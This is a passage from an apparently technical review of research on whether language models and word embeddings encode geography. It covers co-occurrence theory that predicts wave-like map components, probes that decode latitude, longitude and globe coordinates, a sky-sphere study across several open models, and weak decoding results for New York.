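The entity vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Each vector is already tied to the correct place, whereas the model has to infer the place from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz acknowledges both advantages and presents the vectors as proof that associations can be enough once the right place is known, not as a fair competitor to a transformer. The largest transformer in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, and Barenholtz notes that much larger models might generalise better.

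Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even for places held out of the probe's training, can't distinguish an internal map from word associations. The evidence supports this claim, and Barenholtz explicitly declines to conclude that language models lack such a map. The evidence doesn't rule out that a layout derived from word associations is a map, since a model trained only on text has to get its geography from text.

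To separate the possibilities, Barenholtz suggests testing places whose location differs from what their names and associations imply. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, might be one, because it shares a language, a currency and a national government with Paris but lies on the north-eastern coast of South America. However, texts about Cayenne also mention Brazil and the Amazon, so researchers would first have to check what location can be decoded from its static vector.

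## Why word statistics produce map-like shapes

Probes can recover a good deal of geography from static word vectors, so the words that appear near a place name must carry information about where the place is. Karkada and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why this information forms a layout rather than a set of unrelated clues. They assume that how often two place names appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between the places. They prove that, for places on a regular grid, a simple word-embedding model will then learn vectors that vary smoothly across the map.

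### Counting which words appear together

The theory starts from a large table with one row and one column for every word. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i in the text, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The entry in row i and column j is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ((Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) / 2)

This table is the normalized co-occurrence matrix. An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they appear together three times as often, and −2 if they never do. It can't exceed 2. Without normalization, the table would mostly reflect how common each word is. For example, Paris appears near almost every word more often than Lille does. Entries that aren't close to −2 or 2 are nearly equal to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ), an older measure called pointwise mutual information.

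Karkada and colleagues computed the table for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight.

### From the table to the vectors

Word2Vec adjusts its vectors until words that often appear together have similar ones. In earlier work, some of the same researchers showed that this is close to choosing the vectors w that minimise

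Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

over all pairs of words. The inner product wᵢ · wⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The table has 625 million entries, and vectors with a few hundred numbers each can't match them all. The best they can do is reproduce the table's strongest patterns.

These patterns are the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers v, one per word, that the table only rescales. For every word i,

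Mᵢ₁v₁ + Mᵢ₂v₂ + Mᵢ₃v₃ + … = λvᵢ

where the eigenvalue λ is the same for all the words. If each word gets d numbers, the best choice is to take the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues, scale each to length 1 and multiply it by √λ. The first number in the vector for "Paris" is then the entry for "Paris" in the first of these lists, the second number is its entry in the second list, and so on.

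### Four towns around a lake

Suppose four towns lie at equal intervals around a lake, and M is 1 for a town with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for towns on opposite shores.

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| East | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| South | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| West | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The list (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector. The row for North gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the row for East gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the other two rows give −0.75 and 0, so the table multiplies the list by 0.75, which is its eigenvalue. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, while (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of only 0.25. The last eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), has an eigenvalue of 2.25, but it gives every town the same number, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the average.

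The two lists with eigenvalue 0.75 are slow waves that rise and fall once on a trip around the lake. Used as coordinates, they put North at (1, 0), East at (0, 1), South at (−1, 0) and West at (0, −1), apart from a change of scale. This is the correct layout, although the table contains no coordinates. The list (1, −1, 1, −1) is a faster wave that rises and falls twice. As a third coordinate, it raises North and South and lowers East and West, which bends the ring into a saddle. The months form the same shape, which is why Modell and colleagues saw their circle rise and fall along a third component.

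Waves appear because moving every name one place around the lake would leave every entry in the table unchanged. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry makes the eigenvectors sines and cosines for any evenly spaced ring, or any grid that wraps around at its edges. The eigenvalue of each wave depends on how M falls with distance. When M declines smoothly, long waves account for most of the decline, so the longest waves have the largest eigenvalues.

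### Maps with edges

Karkada and colleagues also solve the case of a line with two ends, which is closer to a country because it doesn't wrap around. They use M = exp(−d/s), where d is the distance between two places and s sets how quickly the association fades. At a distance of s, M has fallen to 37 percent of its value at zero distance. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, some of them shifted by a constant, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles along the line. If s is half the length of the line, their formulas show that the first four waves account for 45, 20, 9 and 6 percent of the variance.

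The first wave runs from a low near one end to a high near the other, so it roughly orders the places, but it always turns back slightly before the ends. With the same value of s, a place at the end of the line gets the same first coordinate as a place 55 percent of the way from the middle to that end. The second wave is an arch, which separates those two places. Plotting the two waves against each other gives a horseshoe.

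On a two-dimensional map, the slowest waves run north–south and east–west, and together they reproduce the layout. The next ones bend it into a curved sheet, and faster waves add smaller and smaller ripples. When Karkada and colleagues computed the shape for square grids with edges, it reproduced the centre of the grid accurately but distorted the edges. A plot of the top two components could therefore misplace coastal or border cities even if the text treated every place alike.

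### How a probe turns waves into coordinates

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the waves, and the right weights turn the sum into a straight line. For positions x from −1 to 1 on a line that wraps around,

x = (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first of these sine waves accounts for 61 percent of the variance in position, the first five for 89 percent and the first ten for 94 percent. The ripples that make the sheet look less like a map therefore help a probe locate places more precisely.

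Karkada and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose the places form a large, evenly spaced grid in D dimensions that wraps around, and a probe sees only the top r components. Then some linear probe has a squared error, as a share of the variance in the coordinates, of at most

(6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

where V is 2 on a line and π on a map. For large r, this falls as r to the power −1/D, which means 1/r on a line but only 1/√r on a map. The rate is slower on a map because latitude and longitude depend only on waves that run exactly north–south or east–west. The top components also include all the diagonal waves that vary equally slowly, and these don't help. For a map, the bound guarantees an R² of about 0.88 with 100 components and 0.94 with 400.

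The guarantee applies only to the best fit to all the places at once, so it doesn't cover places left out of a probe's training. Karkada and colleagues checked the rate on word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 of those years. The training error fell as predicted, but the error on the other years jumped when the probe had about as many components as training years. They didn't run this check on a map, where the error should fall more slowly.

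The bound also assumes that the components contain only geography. With 300 components, it would guarantee an R² of at least 0.93, somewhat above the 0.86 and 0.87 that Barenholtz got from 300 components of Llama-2-7B. Lower values are expected for the model because some of its leading components separate types of place.

### What the theory implies for distances

The theory also predicts how distances between vectors relate to distances on the ground. The numbers that follow are derived from the theory, not measured in any model. The derivation uses M = exp(−d/s) and requires that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the table completely.

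The inner product of two places' vectors is then Mᵢⱼ, and the squared distance between the vectors is

Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ = 2(1 − exp(−d/s))

| Distance on the ground | Distance between vectors | If distances were in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1s | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| 5s | 1.41 | 22 |

Places further apart on the ground always have vectors further apart, but the two distances are not proportional. The third pair of places is 50 times as far apart as the first, but its vectors are only about 3.2 times as far apart. No two vectors can be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart, so all pairs of places separated by more than a few multiples of s have vectors almost the same distance apart. Even at short distances, the distance between vectors is about √(2d/s), so doubling the distance on the ground multiplies the distance between vectors by only about 1.4.

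The choice of correlation therefore matters when researchers compare the two sets of distances. If a model's vectors followed geography exactly as this theory predicts, the rank correlation for places spread evenly along a line of length 5s would be exactly 1, but the ordinary correlation would be about 0.82.

Measuring along the shape, as Modell and colleagues recommend, only partly solves the problem, because the total length depends on how many places lie along the way. Ten hops of 0.1s add up to a length of 4.4, but a hundred hops of 0.01s, which cover the same real distance, add up to 14. The total is therefore proportional to real distance only where places are evenly spaced.

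Using fewer dimensions can make the map more accurate. For the towns around the lake, all three waves put neighbours 1 apart and opposite towns 1.22 apart. Without the fast wave, these distances are 0.87 and 1.22. Their ratio is 1.41, exactly the same as for the straight-line distances between the towns.

The derived distances also depend on how often a name appears near itself. In the data for months, Karkada and colleagues found that M falls as the gap between two months grows, almost exactly as their curve predicts, except for a month paired with itself. They point out that changing this one value adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the waves unchanged, but it does change the distances. If a name's entry with itself were 2 instead of 1, the three distances in the table would be 1.48, 1.81 and 2.00, which are even further from proportion.

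### The 48 states

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on geography using the 48 contiguous US states. They built a theoretical table in which M depends only on the distance between the centres of two states, and computed its leading eigenvectors numerically. They compared these with the principal components of three sets of vectors from trained models. The first set came from their Wikipedia word embeddings, and the second from EmbeddingGemma, a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector. The third came from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, given the prompt "The location of the US state" followed by a state's name.

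The leading components varied gradually across a map of the country in all three, much as the theory predicts. Word embeddings with fewer dimensions matched the predictions better. In Gemma 2 2B, the first component separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest, so the comparison excluded that component.

This evidence is encouraging but fairly loose. The maps were compared by eye, the prompt mentions location, and the rate at which M falls was chosen by inspection, though other choices reportedly give similar patterns. A slow change across 48 states would also result if the vectors encoded only broad regions such as New England and the South.

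### Months that never appear together

Karkada and colleagues took the Wikipedia table and set all 144 entries that pair one month with another, or with itself, to 0, the value for unrelated words. This removed any direct information about which months go together. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers each from the edited table. Surprisingly, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the inner products between their vectors came close to the deleted values. The researchers left May out when finding the components because "may" is also a verb.

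The explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each seasonal word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at 0 and averages to zero over the year. If words appear independently of each other once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

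Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The table then depends only on the gap between two words' favourite times, which is the symmetry that produces waves. Here it follows from a hidden variable, the season, that affects many words at once. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so deleting a fixed number of entries hardly affects them.

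A smaller experiment supports this account. Karkada and colleagues built a table from only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again without the month–month entries, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. In a further test, the error fell as they added more helper words, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

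They argue that geography should work the same way, with position as the hidden variable. Barenholtz found words that could serve the same role as "ski", such as "dengue" for the south and British spellings for the east. If they are right, two cities could get similar vectors through such shared words alone, as Memphis and Nashville could in Louwerse and Zwaan's newspapers. But the deletion experiment tested only months of the year. An equivalent test for geography would delete every entry that pairs one city with another and check whether the map remains.

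The result also depends on using far fewer dimensions than there are words. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could also reproduce the deleted entries, and the argument would no longer imply that the circle survives. The distance calculation above assumes as many dimensions as words, so its numbers don't apply directly to ordinary word vectors.

### Does co-occurrence depend only on distance?

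The assumption holds well for the months of the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) rederived the theory for a wider class of symmetries, including those of a sphere, and tested it on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The gap between two months accounted for 87 percent of the variance in their entries. The predicted positions of the months also matched the real ones, with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

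For places, the assumption holds on average, but less closely. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) compared how similarly pairs of city names are used in Wikipedia with how far apart the cities are, and found a "strikingly high correlation". But it first sorted the pairs into 1,000 groups by similarity and averaged the distances within each group, which hides how much individual pairs differ.

Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, measured how often pairs drawn from 100 large US cities appear together in more than 500,000 Guardian articles. After allowing for how often the newspaper mentions each city, they found that joint mentions are inversely proportional to distance raised to the power 0.23. This is a weak effect, since a pair ten times as far apart appears together only about 41 percent less often. The effect also depends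 on the topic, with an exponent of 0.61 for disasters, which tend to hit neighbouring cities together, 0.08 for sport and 0.03 for human-interest stories. Some kinds of text may therefore contribute more than others to a model's map.

Their formula is also a power law, which has no fixed scale s, unlike exp(−d/s), which Karkada and colleagues fitted to months and years but not to places. If M followed the logarithm of this power law, squared distances between vectors would grow with the logarithm of real distance. Distances between vectors would then have no ceiling at 1.41, but they would still not be proportional to real distances. The counts cover whole articles, while the table uses words at most 16 apart, so the rate of decline could differ in the table.

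Over long distances, places farther apart can even be more closely related in text than places nearer together. Li, Sen and Hecht (2014), in *Leveraging Advances in Natural Language Processing to Better Understand Tobler’s First Law*, measured how closely related pairs of places are in 20 language editions of Wikipedia, based on links, categories and article text. Places less than 50 kilometres apart were on average in the 93rd percentile of relatedness, and places 1,000 kilometres apart were in the 70th. Relatedness stopped declining steadily at about 850 kilometres in Czech and Catalan and at 2,300 in Japanese. In Western European languages, it rose again near 5,000 kilometres, which they attribute to ties between Western Europe and the US East Coast. If co-occurrence follows the same pattern, London's vector could be closer to New York's than to the vector of a city only 3,000 kilometres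 away.

Unusual places and events also distort the shape. The curve that Karkada and colleagues found for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. Capitals and war zones might distort a map in the same way.

### Borders, shared names and uneven spacing

Borders and languages break the symmetry more systematically, since two towns on opposite sides of a border may share less vocabulary than two equally distant towns in one country. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, analyze the case where co-occurrence follows a tree of concepts instead of a map. They prove that, for regular trees, the leading components that distinguish branches separate the broadest groups first, such as animals from plants, then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They find this pattern in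 word embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its next token.

They don't apply the result to places, but countries within continents also form a tree. Suppose the towns North and East are in one country and South and West are in another, with M = 0.5 between towns in the same country and 0.25 between towns in different countries. Apart from the constant list, the leading eigenvector is now (1, 1, −1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 1. It changes only at the border, so it doesn't distinguish North from East.

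On a map of many places, a step between east and west looks much like a slow wave, except that the wave keeps changing within each country. Worldwide scores barely reflect this difference, because so little of the variation in coordinates is within countries. In real text, association probably both drops at borders and declines gradually with distance.

Karkada and colleagues extend their theory to words with attributes besides season, such as gender or number. They prove that the seasonal waves and the other attributes then occupy perpendicular directions, so the circle remains. But the proof assumes that every combination of season and attribute occurs. This is reasonable for gender, which has little to do with the time of year. The equivalent assumption for places, that every country or language occurs at every position on the map, is not. French-speaking towns, for example, are found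 only in some regions, so nationality and position can't separate in this way.

A name's other meanings can also move its vector out of place. In word embeddings, "May" lies away from the circle of months because it is also a verb. Among the 48 states, Washington shares its name with a city and a president, and Georgia with a country, so their vectors may be out of place too.

Uneven spacing is less damaging. The exact formulas require a regular grid, but one can still compute the eigenvectors for any set of places, as with the states. The equation behind the waves implies that the waves change faster where places are crowded together. A list with many British towns will therefore have components that show Britain in more detail and few that distinguish places in Siberia.

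### From word embeddings to transformers

All of these proofs concern only word embeddings, and they rely on an approximation. They assume that the table has no negative eigenvalues, because no set of vectors can reproduce a table that has them, but about half of the eigenvalues in the Wikipedia table are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that the waves still appear under a modified assumption about symmetry. Their predictions usually match the wavelengths and relative sizes of the waves, but not the overall size of the shape.

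For transformers, the theory is a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. Storan and colleagues say that their theorems cover trained word embeddings, and that applying them to activations "rests on an empirical premise". Karkada and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, which makes it plausible that pairwise statistics shape the activations too. The states and months in Gemma 2 2B fit that view.

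But context also changes a transformer's activations. When Gemma 2 2B receives only the word "May", the word's activation stays off the circle of months in every layer. When "The month of the year is" comes before "May", the activation moves towards its proper place layer by layer. The theory doesn't explain this correction. Place names with several meanings need the same kind of correction, so the theory can't predict how accurately a transformer will place them.

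## Flat sheet or sphere: testing the shape itself

A linear probe for latitude and longitude assumes a flat chart of the world, with its left and right edges in the Pacific. A probe for three coordinates assumes a globe. On a globe of radius 1, a place with latitude φ and longitude λ lies at

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

A flat sheet and a sphere differ most at the edges of the chart. Suva in Fiji is about 1,150 kilometres from Apia in Samoa, but their longitudes are 178 and −172 degrees, so the chart places them almost a full width apart. Within one country, the shapes are hard to tell apart. A straight line through the Earth between the coasts of the mainland United States is only about 2 percent shorter than the route over the surface. A test of shape therefore needs places from all around the world.

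Park, who trained models on geometry problems built from real city coordinates, points out that a nonlinear model has no fundamental reason to favour either a plane or a sphere when representing the Earth's surface.

### Probing for a globe

In "There is a globe in your LLM", jacob_drori trained linear probes to predict the x, y and z coordinates of the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset. The activations came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 70 percent of the way through the model, with no text before the place name. On a held-out fifth of the places, the predictions were on average 535 miles (about 860 kilometres) from the true positions, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

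The post doesn't compare the globe with a flat map, but its result suggests that the activations contain more than latitude and longitude. Along the equator, the globe's x coordinate is highest at the Greenwich meridian and falls in both directions. No weighted sum of latitude and longitude can reproduce that pattern, so if the activations contained only those two values, the probe would miss most of x and its average error would probably be larger than the 535 miles reported.

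Separate country labels would explain the result equally well, because a probe can assign three coordinates to each label as easily as two. jacob_drori also removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model named the wrong country for them, leaving the places that country labels would locate best.

Barenholtz's work on static vectors supports the commenters' objection about word statistics, but that objection is more about the layout's origin than its shape. If associations between places weaken with distance over the Earth's surface, word statistics could also produce a shape that closes up across the Pacific.

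### Comparing shapes on cities

Tiblias and colleagues compared several shapes using their supervised version of multidimensional scaling. Their prompts placed three people in three cities and asked who lived closest to one of them. They took the activation at the last token of that person's city in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They tested four sets of target distances: on a plane, on a cylinder, straight through a sphere, and over the sphere's surface.

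Straight-line distances through a sphere fitted best in all three models. Their scores (the negative logarithm of stress) were 2.135 to 2.285, compared with 1.975 to 2.118 for distances along the sphere's surface and 1.768 to 2.071 for the plane and cylinder. If these are natural logarithms, the typical error was 32 to 34 percent of the typical distance for straight-line distances, 35 to 37 percent for surface distances and 36 to 41 percent for the plane and cylinder.

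These margins are small. The controls with shuffled labels cover only the best shape for each task, so they don't show how well a plane would score by chance. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several equally valid shapes and switch between them depending on the task. The three models answered only 49 to 55 percent of the questions correctly, about what guessing between the other two people would give.

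Feuerstein and colleagues tested whether longitude forms a loop. They divided well-known populated places into three arcs and used a Google embedding model to rank the places along each one. Kendall's τ was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo. It was highest, at 0.848, from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, which means about 92 percent of pairs were in the right order.

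A flat map would be unlikely to produce that last result, because on a straight axis from Tokyo to Manhattan it would put Honolulu beyond Manhattan and Auckland beyond Tokyo. However, the text for each place included its country, as in "Manhattan, United States", and this alone could separate American places from Asian ones. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may be capturing a circle.

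### A sphere of stars

The most careful test of shape, *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026), uses the night sky instead of the Earth. It covers 188 objects, made up of 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. Astronomers locate such objects on an imaginary sphere around us by right ascension and declination, which correspond to longitude and latitude.

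They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies near it, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They ran the resulting 4,700 prompts through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to name a neighbour of the object.

For each layer, the researchers kept the top 8 principal components and fitted a linear regression to the objects' three coordinates on the sphere. They left out one object at a time and predicted its position from the rest. In every model except OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best layers reached an R² of 0.65 to 0.85, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guessing would give a median error of 90 degrees.

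On the Earth's surface, 12 to 21 degrees would be about 1,300 to 2,300 kilometres. This is less precise than the best decoding of places, but the regression used only eight numbers per activation, while most probes for places use thousands. The sphere is therefore prominent in the activations as well as decodable from them. It is weak and spread over many components in early layers, then moves into the top eight in later layers. In many models, the only stronger direction separates stars from constellations, which partly reflects the list, since it consists almost entirely of stars and constellations.

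Leaving out one star doesn't remove its constellation or the other bright stars in it. Shared constellation labels could therefore help the regression, just as other French cities help a probe place Lyon. The median errors are also about the size of a constellation, which typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. But labels are unlikely to explain everything, because many faint constellations have no star on the list, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich report that the successful models placed constellations no worse than other objects.

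### Ruling out the flat chart

Declination is nearly identical to its sine, which is one of the sphere's three coordinates, so it can't distinguish a flat chart from a sphere. The chart's distinctive feature is right ascension, which jumps from 360 degrees back to 0.

Two stars on the celestial equator with right ascensions of 350 and 10 degrees are 20 degrees apart in the sky, as are two at 90 and 110. On a flat chart, the first pair is 340 degrees apart and the second 20, so the first pair's squared distance is 289 times as large. If the activations contained a flat chart, pairs on either side of the jump from 360 to 0 degrees should be unusually far apart.

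Berdnikov and Liokumovich averaged each object's activations over the 25 prompts and computed the squared distance between every pair of objects in the top 8 components. They used squared distances because these add up across perpendicular directions. They then fitted

M = β₁Mₓ + β₂M_y + β₃M_z + β₄M_RA + β₅M_Dec + error

where M is the table of squared distances between activations. The other tables contain the squared differences in each coordinate of the sphere and the chart. The analysis left out constellations that straddle the jump, since they have no clear position on the chart.

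The weight on right ascension was zero or negative. The sphere's weights stayed high even without the coordinate that nearly matches declination. These results rule out a flat chart in the top 8 components, though one could still exist in weaker directions.

An ordinary linear probe can't settle whether the representation is a flat sheet or a sphere. A single sine wave accounts for 61 percent of the variance in position around a circle, so a probe could score fairly well on longitude even if the activations arranged it in a ring.

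The activations also don't seem to form a three-dimensional map with nearby stars closer to the centre. A star's distance from the centre of the decoded sphere had no consistent relation to its real distance. Distance from the centre depended mainly on the type of object, with constellations further out than stars.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich call this the first known curved shape of more than one dimension that isn't a combination of one-dimensional shapes. Tiblias and colleagues had already reported a sphere for cities, but with much weaker evidence against the alternatives.

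### Why the sphere depends on the prompt

Berdnikov and Liokumovich tried 25 generic prompts about things other than nearness, such as "the age of X is estimated to be" and "X was named after". With these prompts, the sphere almost disappeared from the top 8 components, and their R² fell to nearly zero. The top 32 components showed a weak signal that faded in later layers.

The likely reason is that the next word after a prompt about nearness is probably the name of a neighbouring object, so position helps to predict it. After a prompt about age, the next word is a number. The PCA also covers all the prompts at once, so its leading components can reflect other differences between prompts instead of position. Generic prompts, for example, ask about ages, discoverers and myths. Even with the prompts about nearness, one leading direction in the later layers of Mistral Large 2 reflects the last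 word of the prompt.

Gurnee and Tegmark found that putting a question in front of a place name made little difference, but they read the activation at the name. Berdnikov and Liokumovich read only the end of the prompt, so their result doesn't show whether position is prominent at the object's name. They also started with more varied prompts and kept the kind that worked best, so their main scores show how prominent the sphere can become rather than how prominent it usually is.

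### A model that knows the sky without a clear sphere

The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, has much less of a sphere in its activations than models of similar size, but it can still give accurate star positions. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for right ascension and declination and let it reason first, its answers were within 1 degree for over 70 percent of the objects, about as accurate as those of the other reasoning models they tested.

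OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on a special conversation format, but the experiment used plain-text prompts, which might have made the sphere hard to decode. Putting the prompts into that format made the sphere even harder to decode.

This mismatch matters for any claim based on decoded maps. A model can state positions accurately without a clear map in its leading components, perhaps because it has memorised the coordinates as facts. The other reasoning models also state positions with far less error than the regression's 12 to 21 degrees, so the decoded sphere alone can't be the source of their answers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the models use the sphere for.

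### More than a plain sphere

Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same activations to test a prediction from the theory of word statistics. Whereas Karkada and colleagues had derived sine and cosine waves for flat regions, Storan and colleagues proved that the components of the word vectors for objects in the sky are spherical harmonics if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects.

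Spherical harmonics are functions on the surface of a sphere, analogous to sines and cosines on a circle. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z. Each higher degree ℓ adds 2ℓ + 1 patterns that alternate between high and low over shorter distances.

A plain sphere has only the three components of degree 1. The theory allows for five more of degree 2, then seven of degree 3, and so on. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mostly of degree 1, the next four were mostly of degree 2, and degree 3 came after those. The first group has four components instead of three because the direction that separates stars from constellations takes up much of the first component.

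For each model at its best layer, the table shows how much of the variation in similarity between activations the angle between the objects explains on its own, and the R² for predicting position from the top 16 components. The regression had no held-out objects, so its R² values are higher than the earlier ones.

| Model | Similarity explained by angle | R² for position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.93 |
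| Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.07 | 0.63 |

Storan and colleagues count the first five models as clear cases of spherical harmonics and Mixtral as borderline. In gpt-oss-120b the harmonic degrees are scrambled, but the activations still contain some information about position (R² = 0.63). Even in the best model, angle explains only 58 percent of the variation in similarity, so the symmetry the theory assumes is approximate.

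The higher harmonics bend the sphere through extra dimensions, much as a faster wave bent the ring of lakeside towns into a saddle, and this changes the distances between points. On a plain sphere of radius 1, the straight-line distance is 1.41 between objects 90 degrees apart in the sky and 2 between objects on opposite sides. If the degree-2 harmonics contribute half as much to a point's squared length as the degree-1 harmonics, the distance at 90 degrees rises to 1.87. The distance between opposite objects stays at 2, because degree-2 harmonics have the same values at opposite points. The arrangement can still be read, but straight-line distances barely distinguish objects 90 degrees apart from objects on opposite sides.

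Storan and colleagues also found a rougher version of the sphere in ordinary books. They searched 24 old astronomy books for ones in which objects close together in the sky tend to appear together in the text, and found four. Word vectors computed from these four books matched the true positions of 39 objects with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. This result is less surprising because they chose the books by a related measure. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times as large showed no relation between co-occurrence and position, largely because star names such as "Peacock" and "Mimosa" usually mean something else.

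### What a test on cities would need

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained an autoencoder whose features are small groups of directions rather than single directions. They took the group in Mistral-7B that responded most selectively to geographical terms and applied PCA to its outputs for 3,552 cities and their countries and continents. The two-dimensional plot does not resemble a map, because cities and countries occupy separate regions.

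This doesn't contradict the evidence for a sphere. The plot shows the outputs of one learned group rather than whole activations. The top two components could also mostly reflect the type of place, with position captured by other components, as with stars and constellations. The prompts always put "City:" before a city and "Country:" before a country, which could help separate them. Dalili and Mahdavi didn't test whether the cities were arranged by location.

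To determine the shape for cities, researchers could apply the sky regression to places all around the world, including many on both sides of the 180th meridian. They would need extra tables for shared country, language and type of place. Anadyr in Russia and Nome in Alaska are only about 800 kilometres apart, so a large distance between their activations could reflect the border rather than the edge of a flat chart. Each candidate shape would need its own shuffled control. They would also have to read activations both at the name and at the end of the prompt, with questions about nearness and about other things.

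They could also repeat Barenholtz's test with missing continents, using x, y and z instead of latitude and longitude to remove the artificial jump in longitude. If the activations contain a globe, a probe trained without the Americas should still place Lima and Chicago roughly where they belong. If they contain only country labels, the probe would have no basis for doing so.

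## Landmarks and neighbourhoods inside real cities

Far fewer studies have looked for a map of a single city than for a map of the world. The main test in models trained on general text still uses Gurnee and Tegmark's list of 19,838 places in New York. The list comes from a city government database and includes schools, places of worship, bridges, public housing and transit stops. They kept all the buildings of one complex, such as New York University, on the same side of the train-test split, so that a probe couldn't locate a test building from a neighbouring one it was trained on.

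| Model | R², linear | R², nonlinear | Proximity error, borough included | Proximity error, borough held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.319 | 0.470 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

These scores are far below the 0.911 that the same probe reached on world places with Llama-2-70B. Compared with always guessing the average position, the probe reduces the typical error for New York by 12 percent with the smallest model (1 − √(1 − 0.219)) and by 20 percent with the largest. The nonlinear probe did slightly worse than the linear one in all three models, so there is no sign of a nonlinear layout that the linear probe missed. However, the nonlinear probe has over a million weights and can easily overfit a list of this size.

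The results are even weaker for boroughs left out of the training data, and always guessing the middle of the city might do as well. Leaving out a borough removed 72 percent of Llama-2-70B's advantage over random guessing (which gives 0.5), whereas leaving out a country on the world list removed only 22 percent. The probe's success in New York therefore depended heavily on training with other places from the same borough.

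Leaving out a type of place, such as schools, raised the error less. Llama-2-70B's error rose from 0.266 to 0.322, which removed about 24 percent of its advantage. The probe therefore relied largely on information common to different types of place. This could be a shared map or clues such as "Bronx" that appear in the names of both schools and churches.

Gurnee and Tegmark had expected low scores because most of the places are obscure. They describe a minimum level of popularity for their world list but not for New York. Confusion between cities that share place names like "City Hall" is probably not the main difficulty, because telling the model that the place was in New York made little or no difference.

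### What the names give away

The New York scores are so low that the spelling of the names could account for them. The spelling baseline that Garg used for the world list reaches an R² of 0.33 for New York, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Llama-2-7B scores 0.219, which is below that interval, and Llama-2-70B scores 0.359, which is inside it.

By Garg's formula, Llama-2-70B closes only about 4 percent of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score ((0.359 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.04). The corresponding shares for the world and US lists were 63 to 77 percent. Garg concludes that the New York scores can't show whether the model has a map of the city, because borough names and numbers in the text could also produce them. Manhattan's street numbers, for example, increase from south to north, so they indicate location.

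A model's activations can predict location less well than the letters of the name because the probe reads only the last token, and the activation there need not preserve the spelling of the whole name. Garg also allowed nonlinear predictors. These scores are no evidence that Llama-2 has a map of New York, but the comparison doesn't show that it lacks one.

### A forecast without a direct test

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model had its best relative performance on New York, and suggested that sufficiently large models "could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities". They also conjectured that larger models would have a mesh of reference points fine enough to include neighbourhoods.

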